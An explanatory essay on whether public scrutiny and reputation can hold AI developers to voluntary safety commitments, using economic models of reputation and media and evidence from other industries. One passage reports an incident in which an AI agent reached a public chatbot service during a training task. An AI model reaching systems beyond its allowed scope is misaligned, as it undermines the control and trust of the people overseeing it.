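# Can reputation and public scrutiny hold AI developers to their published safety commitments?

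## What have AI developers promised, and who could hold them to it?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have published safety commitments, which are public statements that a developer will or will not do something for the sake of safety. They have promised to test models before release for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to report the results, to protect the models from theft, and in some cases to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous. Courts and regulators have had no power to enforce most of these commitments, so the consequences of breaking one depend on who notices and how they respond.

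### The main sets of promises

The first large set of promises was the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

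The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to "red-team" their models, which means having people deliberately attack or misuse a model to find out what goes wrong, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to guard their unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model; anyone who copies them has the model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report, now usually called a system card, on each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The last two commitments were to prioritize research on societal risks such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

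The terms narrow these commitments considerably. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models more powerful than the best one the company already has, so cheaper, weaker models are exempt. The companies also meant the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept the commitments.

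In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of commitments, with sixteen signatories that included Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, repeats most of the White House list and adds to it. Each company would set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable and explain how it meant to stay below them. If it could not keep the risk below them, it would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Each company would also publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

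A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Three predate the Seoul announcement. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the announcement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such a document in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

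OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, is a fair example of these commitments. OpenAI first describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then sets two capability levels for each danger. In biology and chemistry, a model is at the "High" level if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them. It is at the "Critical" level if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI tests its models against these levels. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate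 for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

So the same company sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and writes the standard for ending the halt. Google DeepMind's version is similar. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the April 2026 edition an improvement but found that it still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

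Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Its safety goals are public targets against which Anthropic will grade itself, "not hard commitments". Anthropic does make some firm promises in the policy, including one to publish a Risk Report, a general assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months.

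### What an outsider can check

These documents ask for four kinds of thing, and they differ a lot in how much anyone outside the company can see.

| What the developer promises | Example | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| A publication | White House commitments: a report on each significant new model | Whether the report exists and when it came out, but not what is missing from it |
| A test | White House commitments: red-teaming by staff and outsiders | The developer's account of the test, or that of an outside tester |
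| A security measure | White House commitments: access to unreleased weights only for staff who need it | Very little, unless there is a leak or a theft |
| A pause | OpenAI's framework: no further development at the Critical level until safeguards are specified | An announcement, if the developer chooses to make one |

Even the first two rows are less reassuring than they look. Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 review of the company's first year under the policy. The company had found that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Still, a weak test makes a model look safer than it is, and a reader of the published results would have struggled to spot the problem if Anthropic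 had not disclosed it.

Tests are easier to check when a second party takes part. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. The institute presumably knew what access it had, so a reporter could ask it as well as the companies.

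Wang and colleagues scored the companies that signed the White House commitments using only the companies' public documents, and most scored zero for protecting model weights. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security could still get one. Companies have a decent reason not to publish security details, since these help thieves.

A pause commitment is probably the hardest kind to check, because it depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer may not be sure itself. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. If Anthropic's own staff find this hard to judge, a journalist has little chance of showing that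 they got it wrong.

Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that a developer allows to test its models or inspect its records, can close part of this gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot that brings four of them (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) into a secure on-site environment to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the procedures in its own policy, but the review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

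### Breaches, revisions and promises too vague to break

A developer commits a breach when it breaks a promise that is still in force. Anthropic's first policy called for new capability tests every three months, and the company says it once finished a round three days late.

In a revision, the developer changes or withdraws the promise before acting against it. OpenAI had said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, it announced that it would consider releasing "high risk" models after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025).

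Of the two, the breach sounds worse, but it is often the revision that matters. Anthropic disclosed its three late days in the same update in which it extended the interval from three months to six. Almost nobody would care about the delay. The new interval allowed twice as much time to pass between tests, and it broke no promise at all. (Anthropic's reason was that rushed tests are worse tests, which may well be right.)

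Revisions are also harder to attack, because the companies reserved the right to make them. The Seoul text says their approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and the reasons. Critics can therefore say that a revised commitment was weaker than it seemed, but not that the company broke it. This matters most for pause commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel grades AI companies for the advocacy group, reports that four leading developers have weakened or voided theirs. A company that softens the pause clause in its own framework may also have broken its Seoul promise, depending on whether the "approaches" that may evolve include the promise itself.

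Some promises are too vague to break. The eighth White House commitment, for example, is to support the development of AI that helps meet society's greatest challenges, and a company could claim to have kept it by selling a model to a hospital. Wang and colleagues found that the commitments as written gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so they had to create thirty yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone.

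### Who could react

Reporters can do little to penalize a developer directly, beyond refusing to repeat its safety claims without questioning them. Their larger role is to inform everyone else. The Politico report on the missing test access is typical. The promise and the delay both existed before the article, which put them side by side.

Customers can stop paying. A person can cancel a subscription and a business can move its work to a rival's model, but only if they have heard about the broken promise and a rival of similar quality exists.

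Employees can speak out or withhold their labour. They are the only audience that sees inside the company, so they are especially important for promises that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic says that it will show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of its staff, keep an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the policy, and not use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid people to criticize the company) to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. The Future of Life Institute faults Meta for actively enforcing such an agreement.

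People can use their votes against a developer only indirectly, by denying them to politicians, who can in turn refuse the developer public contracts, a friendly hearing, or patience with voluntary arrangements. Patience may be the most valuable of these, since the White House commitments were to stand only until regulation replaced them. A developer that wants to delay regulation has a reason to make voluntary commitments look as if they work.

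Anthropic, at least, seems to have written its policy with some of these audiences in mind. It wants the judgements of its outside reviewers to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public as well as our employees", and it looks for reviewers whose reputations give them a reason to be candid.

### What would count as discipline

Reputational discipline means keeping a promise to avoid losing customers, staff, trust or political goodwill. It exists only if the developer does something burdensome that it would not have done unobserved, and both conditions are hard to meet.

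Some of these promises serve a company's commercial interests. The White House text describes red-teaming as "essential for building successful products" and calls for companies to treat their unreleased weights as core intellectual property. A company with no interest in its reputation for safety would still want its products to work and its secrets to stay secret, so keeping such promises is weak evidence that anyone is holding it to them. Delaying a profitable model would be much better evidence.

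The other part is what the same company would have done without public scrutiny, which nobody can observe. Wang and colleagues make a similar point when they ask companies to report what they did under each commitment, partly so that readers can tell whether signing changed anything.

Law is the most obvious rival explanation. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so the timing fits legal pressure at least as well as public pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices line up with California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law currently requires (OpenAI, 2026). An effect of reputation would be easiest to see in those extra practices, though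 they could equally come from fear of lawsuits or from people at OpenAI who think the practices are right.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how hard it is to tell why a company stops work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and said that it would revise its framework. In September it temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. In a November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI attributed the September pause to safety and security work and said that it came "at a real competitive cost". If so, the pause passes the test of cost, but the motive is still unclear. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, links the pause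 to a series of security incidents, in one of which an AI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. An incident like that gives a company several reasons to stop, including the need to fix the fault and the risk of lawsuits, regulatory attention and bad publicity. OpenAI later also used the pause to argue for safety standards that would bind its competitors. According to the same report, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said that the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Outsiders cannot verify either company's account of its motives.

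The order of events would provide better evidence. Suppose a developer drops a safeguard, a newspaper reports it, and the developer restores the safeguard within days, with no new legal duty and no lawsuit in sight. Conviction is a poor explanation for the reversal, because a company acting on conviction would not have waited for the newspaper. The company may have made an honest mistake and learned of it from the article, which is hard to rule out, but scrutiny would still deserve some of the credit. If reputation motivates developers to keep their promises, they should also keep the visible ones better than the hidden ones. Scores based on public documents cannot test this, because they give a zero both to a security measure that a company has carried out but not disclosed and to one that it never started.

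## How could reputation enforce a promise that no court enforces?

Most promises in commerce never reach a court. A restaurant chain promises a good hamburger, and nobody sues over a bad one. The chain keeps its promise, if it does, because it wants customers to come back. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when that motive is strong enough to make a firm keep its promises.

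### What a firm loses when it cheats

Klein and Leffler assume that a firm's managers care only about money and that no court will make them keep their word. Buyers cannot judge the quality of the firm's product in advance, so the firm can charge for a good product and deliver a bad one. Klein and Leffler are much more optimistic about buyers, who they assume know which firm they bought from and tell each other everything. If a firm cheats one buyer, all of them know by the next round of purchases, and nobody will pay that firm for high quality again.

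The firm then compares two sums. Let *H* be its yearly profit while it stays honest, *G* the profit from a single year of cheating, and *r* the interest rate. An income of *H* every year is worth *H*/*r* today, and a single payment of *G* in a year's time is worth *G*/(1 + *r*). The firm keeps its word when

*H* / *r* > *G* / (1 + *r*)

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year honestly and could make $50 million in one year by cheating. At an interest rate of 5%, honesty is worth $200 million and cheating about $48 million, so the firm stays honest. At 25%, each is worth $40 million. At any higher rate the firm cheats, even though its customers and product are the same.

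If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, *H* is zero. The firm then has no future profit to lose, so it will cheat even if every buyer would find out at once. To keep it honest, buyers have to pay somewhat more than a good product costs to make. Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money".

Expected future profit also gives a firm a reason to keep its promises. Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller price premium to stay honest, because most of the profit it could lose is in the future. This should help reputation hold AI developers to their commitments, since they can have a great deal to lose even if they earn little today.

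The interest rate may weaken this mechanism. In this formula, a high *r* can stand for anything that makes the future count for less, including a belief that the next year or two will settle which company dominates the industry. Klein and Leffler describe the extreme case, in which everyone knows when a firm will close. No premium can keep the firm honest in its last year, because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for quality in that year, so the year before becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier year, back to the present. The mechanism can still work if the end date is uncertain. But a developer whose leaders thought that one more model would decide the race would be in much the same position as a firm in its last year.

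The generous assumptions about buyers also matter. If buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and the cheat bears only a share of the loss. A vague public impression that "AI companies" break their promises has this effect, since it hurts careful developers about as much as careless ones. Cheating also becomes more profitable when buyers forget the last scandal, or when new buyers who never heard about it keep arriving. But a firm with many products can have more at stake. Google could lose some of its phone and advertising business over a broken AI promise if customers hold it against the whole company.

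Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm has enough at stake. The economists Rasmusen and Perri point out that buyers would have to know a firm's production costs to judge whether a given price keeps it honest. Klein and Leffler's partial answer is spending that the firm cannot recover, such as advertising or an expensive shop front. Buyers can see this spending without knowing the firm's costs, and it works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if customers leave. With a safety promise, however, outsiders usually have more trouble judging what the firm would gain by breaking it. Everyone can see that a large developer has a valuable name, but hardly anyone outside knows what it would gain by skipping a test or releasing a model three months early.

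Klein and Leffler allow that other ways of enforcing a promise may cost less than reputation. An ordinary contract may cost less when an outsider can measure quality cheaply. When contracts are expensive to write and enforce, and the quick profit from cheating is large, they suggest that government standards may cost less. A pause commitment seems to fit the second case, because its terms are hard to define and a developer could make a lot of money by ignoring it.

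### When users depend on the press

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers find out that a product is bad by using it. An AI developer's customers will not discover a skipped safety test that way, so somebody has to investigate and publish the findings, and customers have to pay attention. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models this process mathematically.

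In each round, one user meets one developer, who has made its product either safe, at an extra cost *c*, or unsafe. If the user adopts the product, the developer gains *b* either way. The user gains from a safe product and loses more from an unsafe one, but cannot tell which it is. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others follow free media whose recommendations are no better than chance, and a fourth group pays for investigative media that are right with probability *q*. Users and developers copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best move, so successful strategies spread.

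The developer's payoff depends on which kind of user it meets.

| The user | Payoff if unsafe | Payoff if safe | Gain from being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| never adopts | 0 | −*c* | −*c* |
| always adopts | *b* | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| follows the free media | 0.5*b* | 0.5*b* − *c* | −*c* |
| follows the investigative media | (1 − *q*)*b* | *qb* − *c* | (2*q* − 1)*b* − *c* |

The last column is arithmetic from the paper's payoff table: the safe payoff minus the unsafe one. Only the users who follow investigative media give the developer any reason to be safe. All the others treat safe and unsafe developers alike, so with them safety is pure cost. If *x* is the share of users who follow investigative media, averaging over all users gives the condition for safety to pay:

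*x*(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*

The factor 2*q* − 1 measures how informative the reporting is. It equals 1 when reporters are always right and 0 when they are guessing. With three values that the paper uses, *q* = 0.9, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.1, *x* must exceed 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.4), or about 31%. If safety costs twice as much, the required share doubles to about 63%. If reporters are right only 60% of the time, with *c* back at 0.1, the required share is 125%, so no share of users is enough.

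These quantities have no units and describe no real company, so the 31% is not an estimate of anything. They do show that the incentive shrinks faster than reporters' accuracy. When accuracy falls by a third, from 90% to 60%, developers' incentive falls by three-quarters.

False accusations weaken a developer's incentive to keep its safety promises as much as missed breaches do. A developer invests in safety because the press will treat it better than a careless rival, and every false accusation narrows that difference. An outlet that condemned every developer, or praised every developer, would give none of them a reason to improve. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave such bias out of their model, although they note that many real commentators on AI are consistently enthusiastic or consistently critical.

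### The complacency cycle

Scrutiny costs money, so users buy it only while they have a fair chance of meeting an unsafe developer. In one of the paper's settings, a safe product is worth 0.4 to a user, an unsafe one is worth −0.8, and investigative reporting with *q* = 0.9 costs 0.05. By arithmetic from these payoffs, a user does better to adopt every product without paying for reporting once more than about 88% of developers are safe.

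This produces a cycle. Accurate reporting makes unsafe products unprofitable, and most developers become safe. Users then stop paying for scrutiny, *x* falls, and unsafe developers start to profit from users who no longer check. Accurate reporting becomes worth paying for again, and users return to it. If the real market works anything like this, scrutiny will be weakest after a long run of good behaviour.

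In the same setting, the whole population can also settle into a worse state, where every developer is unsafe and no user adopts. This can happen once fewer than about 30% of developers are safe, because even accurate reporting is then not worth its price and a user does best to adopt nothing. When Correia da Fonseca and colleagues started a run with half the developers safe, it went into the cycle, but a run that started with 45% safe collapsed into the worse state.

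Such a small change matters because users and developers adjust at the same time. Being safe lowers a developer's payoff by 0.2 in this setting, so developers have a reason to be safe only when about 63% of users follow investigative media. The runs begin with far fewer, so developers at first drift towards unsafe products. The outcome then depends on whether enough users turn to accurate reporting before safe developers become too rare to be worth looking for.

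To find out how common collapse was, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 different starting mixtures of strategies, with a lower cost of safety. Of these, 38.6% ended with unsafe products and no adoption. That figure is a share of points on an evenly spaced grid, and nobody knows where on that grid the AI market belongs, so it is not the chance of failure in the real world. In a second version of the model, which has a limited number of players who occasionally try a new strategy at random, populations regularly recovered even when they began with every developer unsafe and every user abstaining. Since people already use AI products very widely, complacency is probably a more relevant danger than collapse.

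### Who pays for the investigation

The investigative outlets in that model always investigate, even when it doesn't benefit them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same group, describes a related model in which commentators choose whether to investigate. It also adds a regulator that can choose whether to do its job. A commentator gains reputation from a correct recommendation and loses it from a wrong one. Investigating guarantees a correct recommendation but costs money, while guessing is free.

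From their equations, a commentator does better to investigate when

share of users who listen × chance that a guess is wrong × reputation at stake > cost of investigating

A newspaper that reports on whether an AI company ran the tests it promised gains credit if it is right and damages its reputation if it is wrong. If everyone listens and a guess would be wrong half the time, investigating is worthwhile only if the credit and the damage together are worth more than twice what the investigation costs. That condition is hard to meet, because the work is slow and technical and few readers will ever learn whether the article was right.

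Balabanova and colleagues first ran the model with commentators who always report accurately on developers. Developers built safe products and users trusted the reports, even though regulators did nothing. They then let commentators follow their own interests. When commentators gained little from accuracy and lost little from error, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Higher rewards for accuracy or higher penalties for error restored accurate reporting.

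In this model, commentators can do a regulator's work, but where they check developers well, regulators stop paying for serious checks of their own. This saves money as long as commentators keep checking well. In the complacency cycle, however, users lose interest in scrutiny just when most products are safe, and by then the regulator may have stopped checking too. Neither paper models the two effects together. The users in Balabanova and colleagues' model cannot become complacent, because they either follow commentators or adopt nothing.

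The researchers also tried having commentators investigate the regulator instead of the developers. Effective regulation, safe products and user trust then persisted together across a wide range of settings, but not when regulation was very expensive and even an unsafe product benefited the user slightly.

As a further check, Balabanova and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles. The AI commentators investigated when the reward for accuracy was high enough, roughly as the theory predicts. This adds little evidence about how editors behave, because each model received a complete list of payoffs and an instruction to maximize its own.

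Balabanova and colleagues conclude that whether the arrangement works depends largely on how hard investigation is. They therefore recommend that developers and regulators be more transparent as institutions, as well as about the AI systems themselves. On this view, a promise to publish something is more useful than it may seem, because a system card, for example, fulfils one promise and also makes several others easier to check.

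### Promises that protect other people

All of this concerns products that harm their users. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge this limit, using the example of a health app that gives patients bad advice, and leave wider harms to society for future work. But many of the most important promises by AI developers protect people who may never use the product. If a developer fails to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be its customers.

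A business that uses a model to write software loses nothing when the developer weakens the model's safeguards against biological misuse. It may even prefer the weaker safeguards, since the model then refuses fewer harmless requests. In the payoff table, the unsafe product is now worth as much to the user as the safe one. A selfish user should then always adopt and never pay for reports about safety, however accurate or cheap they are. So *x* falls to zero, and no value of *q* can make up for it.

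Customers who care only about the product therefore cannot enforce this kind of promise. The pressure has to come from those with another reason to care, such as customers with moral concerns, companies worried about their own reputations, employees, or voters.

The penalty is also limited, because a developer can lose no more than it is worth. Harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework calls severe could exceed that amount. If it did, even a developer that was certain to lose all its customers after a disaster would have too little reason to prevent one.

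### Rivals

The media models also leave out competition between developers. In these models, a developer's earnings depend on its own product and the users it meets, not on what other developers release. In reality, a developer that delays a model for safety may lose business to one that does not.

A crude way to include this is to add the expected loss to *c*. In the worked example, where 31% of users had to follow accurate reporting, a loss of 0.1 to rivals raises the required share to 63%. A loss of 0.25 raises it above 100%, so reputation can no longer enforce the promise. This most affects promises that slow a developer down. Publishing a report barely weakens a developer's position against its competitors, but a long pause could lose it the lead.

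Competition can also help, because disappointed customers can switch to a rival. In the model, users who distrust a product go without it, which is a sacrifice if the product is useful. Customers who can move to an equally good rival give up much less, although whether AI customers do move is an empirical question. Switching disciplines a developer only if the rival has behaved better. When several leading developers have weakened the same promise, as they have with pause commitments, a customer who objects to one of them gains nothing by moving to another.

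### Why a public promise may be hard to drop

The title of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter article about the promises made in Seoul, *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, sums up the pessimistic view, and the theory so far gives that view considerable support. A reasonable counterargument is that going back on a public promise may harm a developer even if no customer leaves and no regulator acts.

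One risk of breaking a promise is being accused of hypocrisy. People can criticize any company for skipping a test of its models, but if the company had promised to run the test, they can also question its honesty. Those people may include employees who joined because of the promise and officials who have to decide whether to believe the company's next one.

A developer that quietly drops a safety promise may also face legal claims. No court enforces the promise itself, but if the developer used it to sell products or reassure investors, dropping it could make those earlier statements misleading.

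A company may also keep a promise out of habit. Once it has hired people to run tests and built the tests into its release schedule, carrying on is often easier than stopping. Some employees' jobs depend on the promise, and they will notice if a manager tries to do less than it requires.

These costs fit easily into the formula. If they add up to *k*, safety pays when

*x*(2*q* − 1)*b* + *k* > *c*

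In the worked example, a *k* of 0.05 cuts the required share of attentive users from 31% to about 16%. If *k* is larger than *c*, the developer keeps its promise even with no attentive users. It seems plausible that *k* exceeds *c* for cheap, regular duties such as publishing a system card, which may be why a company would keep up a practice long after the press had lost interest.

The argument is much weaker for pause commitments. A company does not build a daily routine around a clause that may go unused for years, and *c* is very large when the clause does apply. A developer can also avoid much of *k* by openly revising the promise first, since critics find a revision harder to attack than a breach.

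Severe consequences for breaking a promise can also make it harder to tell whether the promise was kept. If a developer had to stop work for a year whenever its model crossed a threshold, the people who run and interpret the test would have a strong reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. The developer would formally keep its promise, but its published results would be less reliable, and reporters who depend on them would be more likely to get the story wrong.

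### The conditions for reputation to work

Apart from *k*, the terms that favour safety are multiplied together, so a high value for one cannot make up for a value of zero for another. If half of users follow the reporting and reporters are right three times in four, a careless developer risks losing only a quarter of *b*. A perfectly documented breach does the developer no harm if nobody cares about it, and public anger does little good if people cannot tell which company is responsible.

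Taken together, the theory yields four conditions for reputation to hold a developer to a safety promise:

1. The promise is clear. The media models skip this step, because their developers are simply safe or unsafe and never promise anything. In practice a clear promise makes reporting more accurate. A journalist who cannot judge whether a model is safe can still check whether a promised report came out on time.

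2. Someone detects the breach and can show who committed it. This requires an investigator for whom the work is worth its cost, and enough access to get the answer right well over half the time.

3. The audience cares and has an alternative. For promises that protect third parties, the audience has to care about more than its own use of the product. The alternative depends on who they are: customers need a rival that has behaved better, employees need another job to go to, and politicians need a credible threat to regulate.

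4. The developer values its future. It must expect to lose more from years of lower trust than it would gain by breaking the promise now. This is least likely when a developer believes that its next model will decide the competition, which is also when a pause would cost it the most.

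## How well has reputation enforced company promises in other industries?

AI developers have published most of their safety commitments since 2023, so their record is short. Companies in older industries have falsified accounts, polluted rivers and dropped environmental pledges for decades, and economists have tried to measure what this cost them. Estimates of the cost in lost reputation range from several times the legal penalties to nothing detectable.

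### What false accounts cost

A reputational penalty is what a company loses because people trust it less, beyond fines, damages and repair costs. Researchers usually estimate it from share prices. When bad news about a company comes out, the total value of its shares falls by roughly what investors expect the news to cost the company. Researchers then subtract the fines and other costs unrelated to trust.

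Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) applied this method to false accounting in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*. They collected all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the American stock-market regulator) and the Department of Justice brought from 1978 to 2002. For each company, they added up the falls in its share price, relative to the market, on the days news of the case came out. In the 384 cases with enough data, the average company lost 38% of its market value.

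Part of that loss only corrects an inflated share price. If false accounts make a company look worth $165 million when it is worth $150 million, its market value should fall by $15 million when the truth comes out, even if nobody trusts it any less. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction from the assets that companies later wrote off. It accounted for about 25% of the total loss of $152.5 billion, and fines and shareholder lawsuits accounted for another 9%. The researchers attribute the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, shareholders lost that dollar, plus $0.36 to legal penalties and $2.71 to lost reputation.

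The estimate for reputation is the loss that remains after subtracting the other estimates, so it includes some costs that have little to do with trust, such as the time managers spend on an investigation. Companies may also falsify their accounts because they are already failing, and those companies might have lost some of the money anyway. But among the 194 companies that survived, the share attributed to reputation was even higher, at 73%. Karpoff and colleagues also chose methods that would tend to understate the loss from reputation, such as treating each company's largest write-off as a correction of the fraud, although many write-offs had other causes. Their estimate could be much too high and lost reputation would still have cost the companies far more than the legal penalties did.

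Investors also reacted early. Shares fell by an average of 25% on the day of the event that drew the SEC's attention, compared with about 10% when the authorities first announced a case. When Karpoff and colleagues could identify that event, it was usually the company's own disclosure of an accounting irregularity. The law required those companies to keep accurate books, and their auditors could alarm investors by resigning. AI developers are only beginning to let outsiders check their work in a similar way, so a developer that misreported a safety test might never have to correct the record.

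### When the victims are outsiders

By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so reputation explains little of the loss. The asset manager Mirova summarizes the paper's main figures.

| | False accounts | Environmental violations |
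|---|---|---|
| Cases | 585 enforcement actions, 1978–2002 | 478 violations, 1980–2000 |
| Average fall in share value | 38%, over all the news about a case | 1.69%, when the press first reported an allegation |
| Legal penalties | About 9% of the loss in share value | More than the average loss in share value |
| Estimated reputational penalty | About two-thirds of the loss | Statistically indistinguishable from zero |
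| Typical victims | The company's investors | People with no dealings with the company |

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly had penalty data for 148 of the violations. According to Mirova, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, while the average share loss was only 0.62%. If we exclude cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the share loss could be reputational, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Investors seem to have been estimating the fine, since share losses tended to be larger when the eventual fine was larger. Neither the type of harm nor the cost of the clean-up made a clear difference.

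Mirova points out that the sample predates social media and mainstream sustainable investing, which may have strengthened the effect of reputation. The one follow-up among these studies, *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019), gives that idea little support. It reproduced the original result, then repeated the analysis with more recent violations. Share prices fell less than before, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant.

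An earlier paper on the same subject, Karpoff, Lott and Rankine's *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (1999), explains why customers may not punish a company for polluting. Suppose an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. This hurts fishermen downstream, but they can't stop buying the company's products because they never bought any. Its customers could stop buying, but the dumping doesn't affect the products they get. The paper also presents the opposing case, that some customers and employees care about the environment and that a waste company with a bad record may struggle to find a site for its next incinerator. These effects may be real in particular cases, but on average they were too small to show up in share prices.

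Another explanation for the gap between the two kinds of case is that investors punish dishonesty, whoever the victim is. False accounts mislead the investors who set the share price, while a chemical spill can be an accident. Product recalls help separate the two explanations, since a faulty product hurts customers even if nobody lied about it. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine cite earlier research that found reputational penalties after recalls, as well as after fraud and false advertising. This suggests that the victim's identity does matter, and that markets penalize harm to a company's own customers and investors much more than harm to outsiders. But none of these studies isolates the victim's identity from other factors.

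Customers may leave an AI developer that fails to protect their data, but most have no similar reason to leave one with weak safeguards against biological weapons.

Dishonesty might still give customers a reason to leave. A developer that fabricates the results of a biological-weapons test gives customers reason to doubt its other claims, including those about reliability and data security, whereas openly skipping the test tells them nothing about the quality of the product. The closest parallel in the 1999 sample is FMC Corp., which prosecutors indicted in 1980 for giving regulators false data about a chemical it had released into a West Virginia river. But the averages combine that case with ruptured storage tanks and old contamination, so they cannot show whether investors punished dishonesty more severely.

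### A pledge without sanctions

All of those companies faced the law as well as public opinion. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a better guide to how companies behave under a voluntary pledge. According to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the industry's trade association started the programme in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Participating companies adopted shared codes of practice for managing environmental, health and safety risks.

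King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Optimists expected such a shared institution to spread better environmental practice among companies, while critics expected companies to exploit it because it had no explicit sanctions. King and Lenox concluded that this opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform, even in a powerful self-regulatory institution, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

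Part of the problem is that chemical companies share a reputation. As Lenox explains, the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. A company that did little could still benefit from the industry's improved image. Yet according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox also said that the industry as a whole had become cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Public pressure may therefore improve an industry's conduct even when its formal pledge does little to bind individual companies.

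The White House and Seoul commitments had the same weakness, since they created no sanctions for companies that ignored them. But AI companies should be less tempted to free-ride, because OpenAI and Google are much better known to the public than makers of industrial solvents, and a reporter can easily say which company broke a promise. Developers' own safety frameworks also make it easier to assign blame, because each belongs to a single company.

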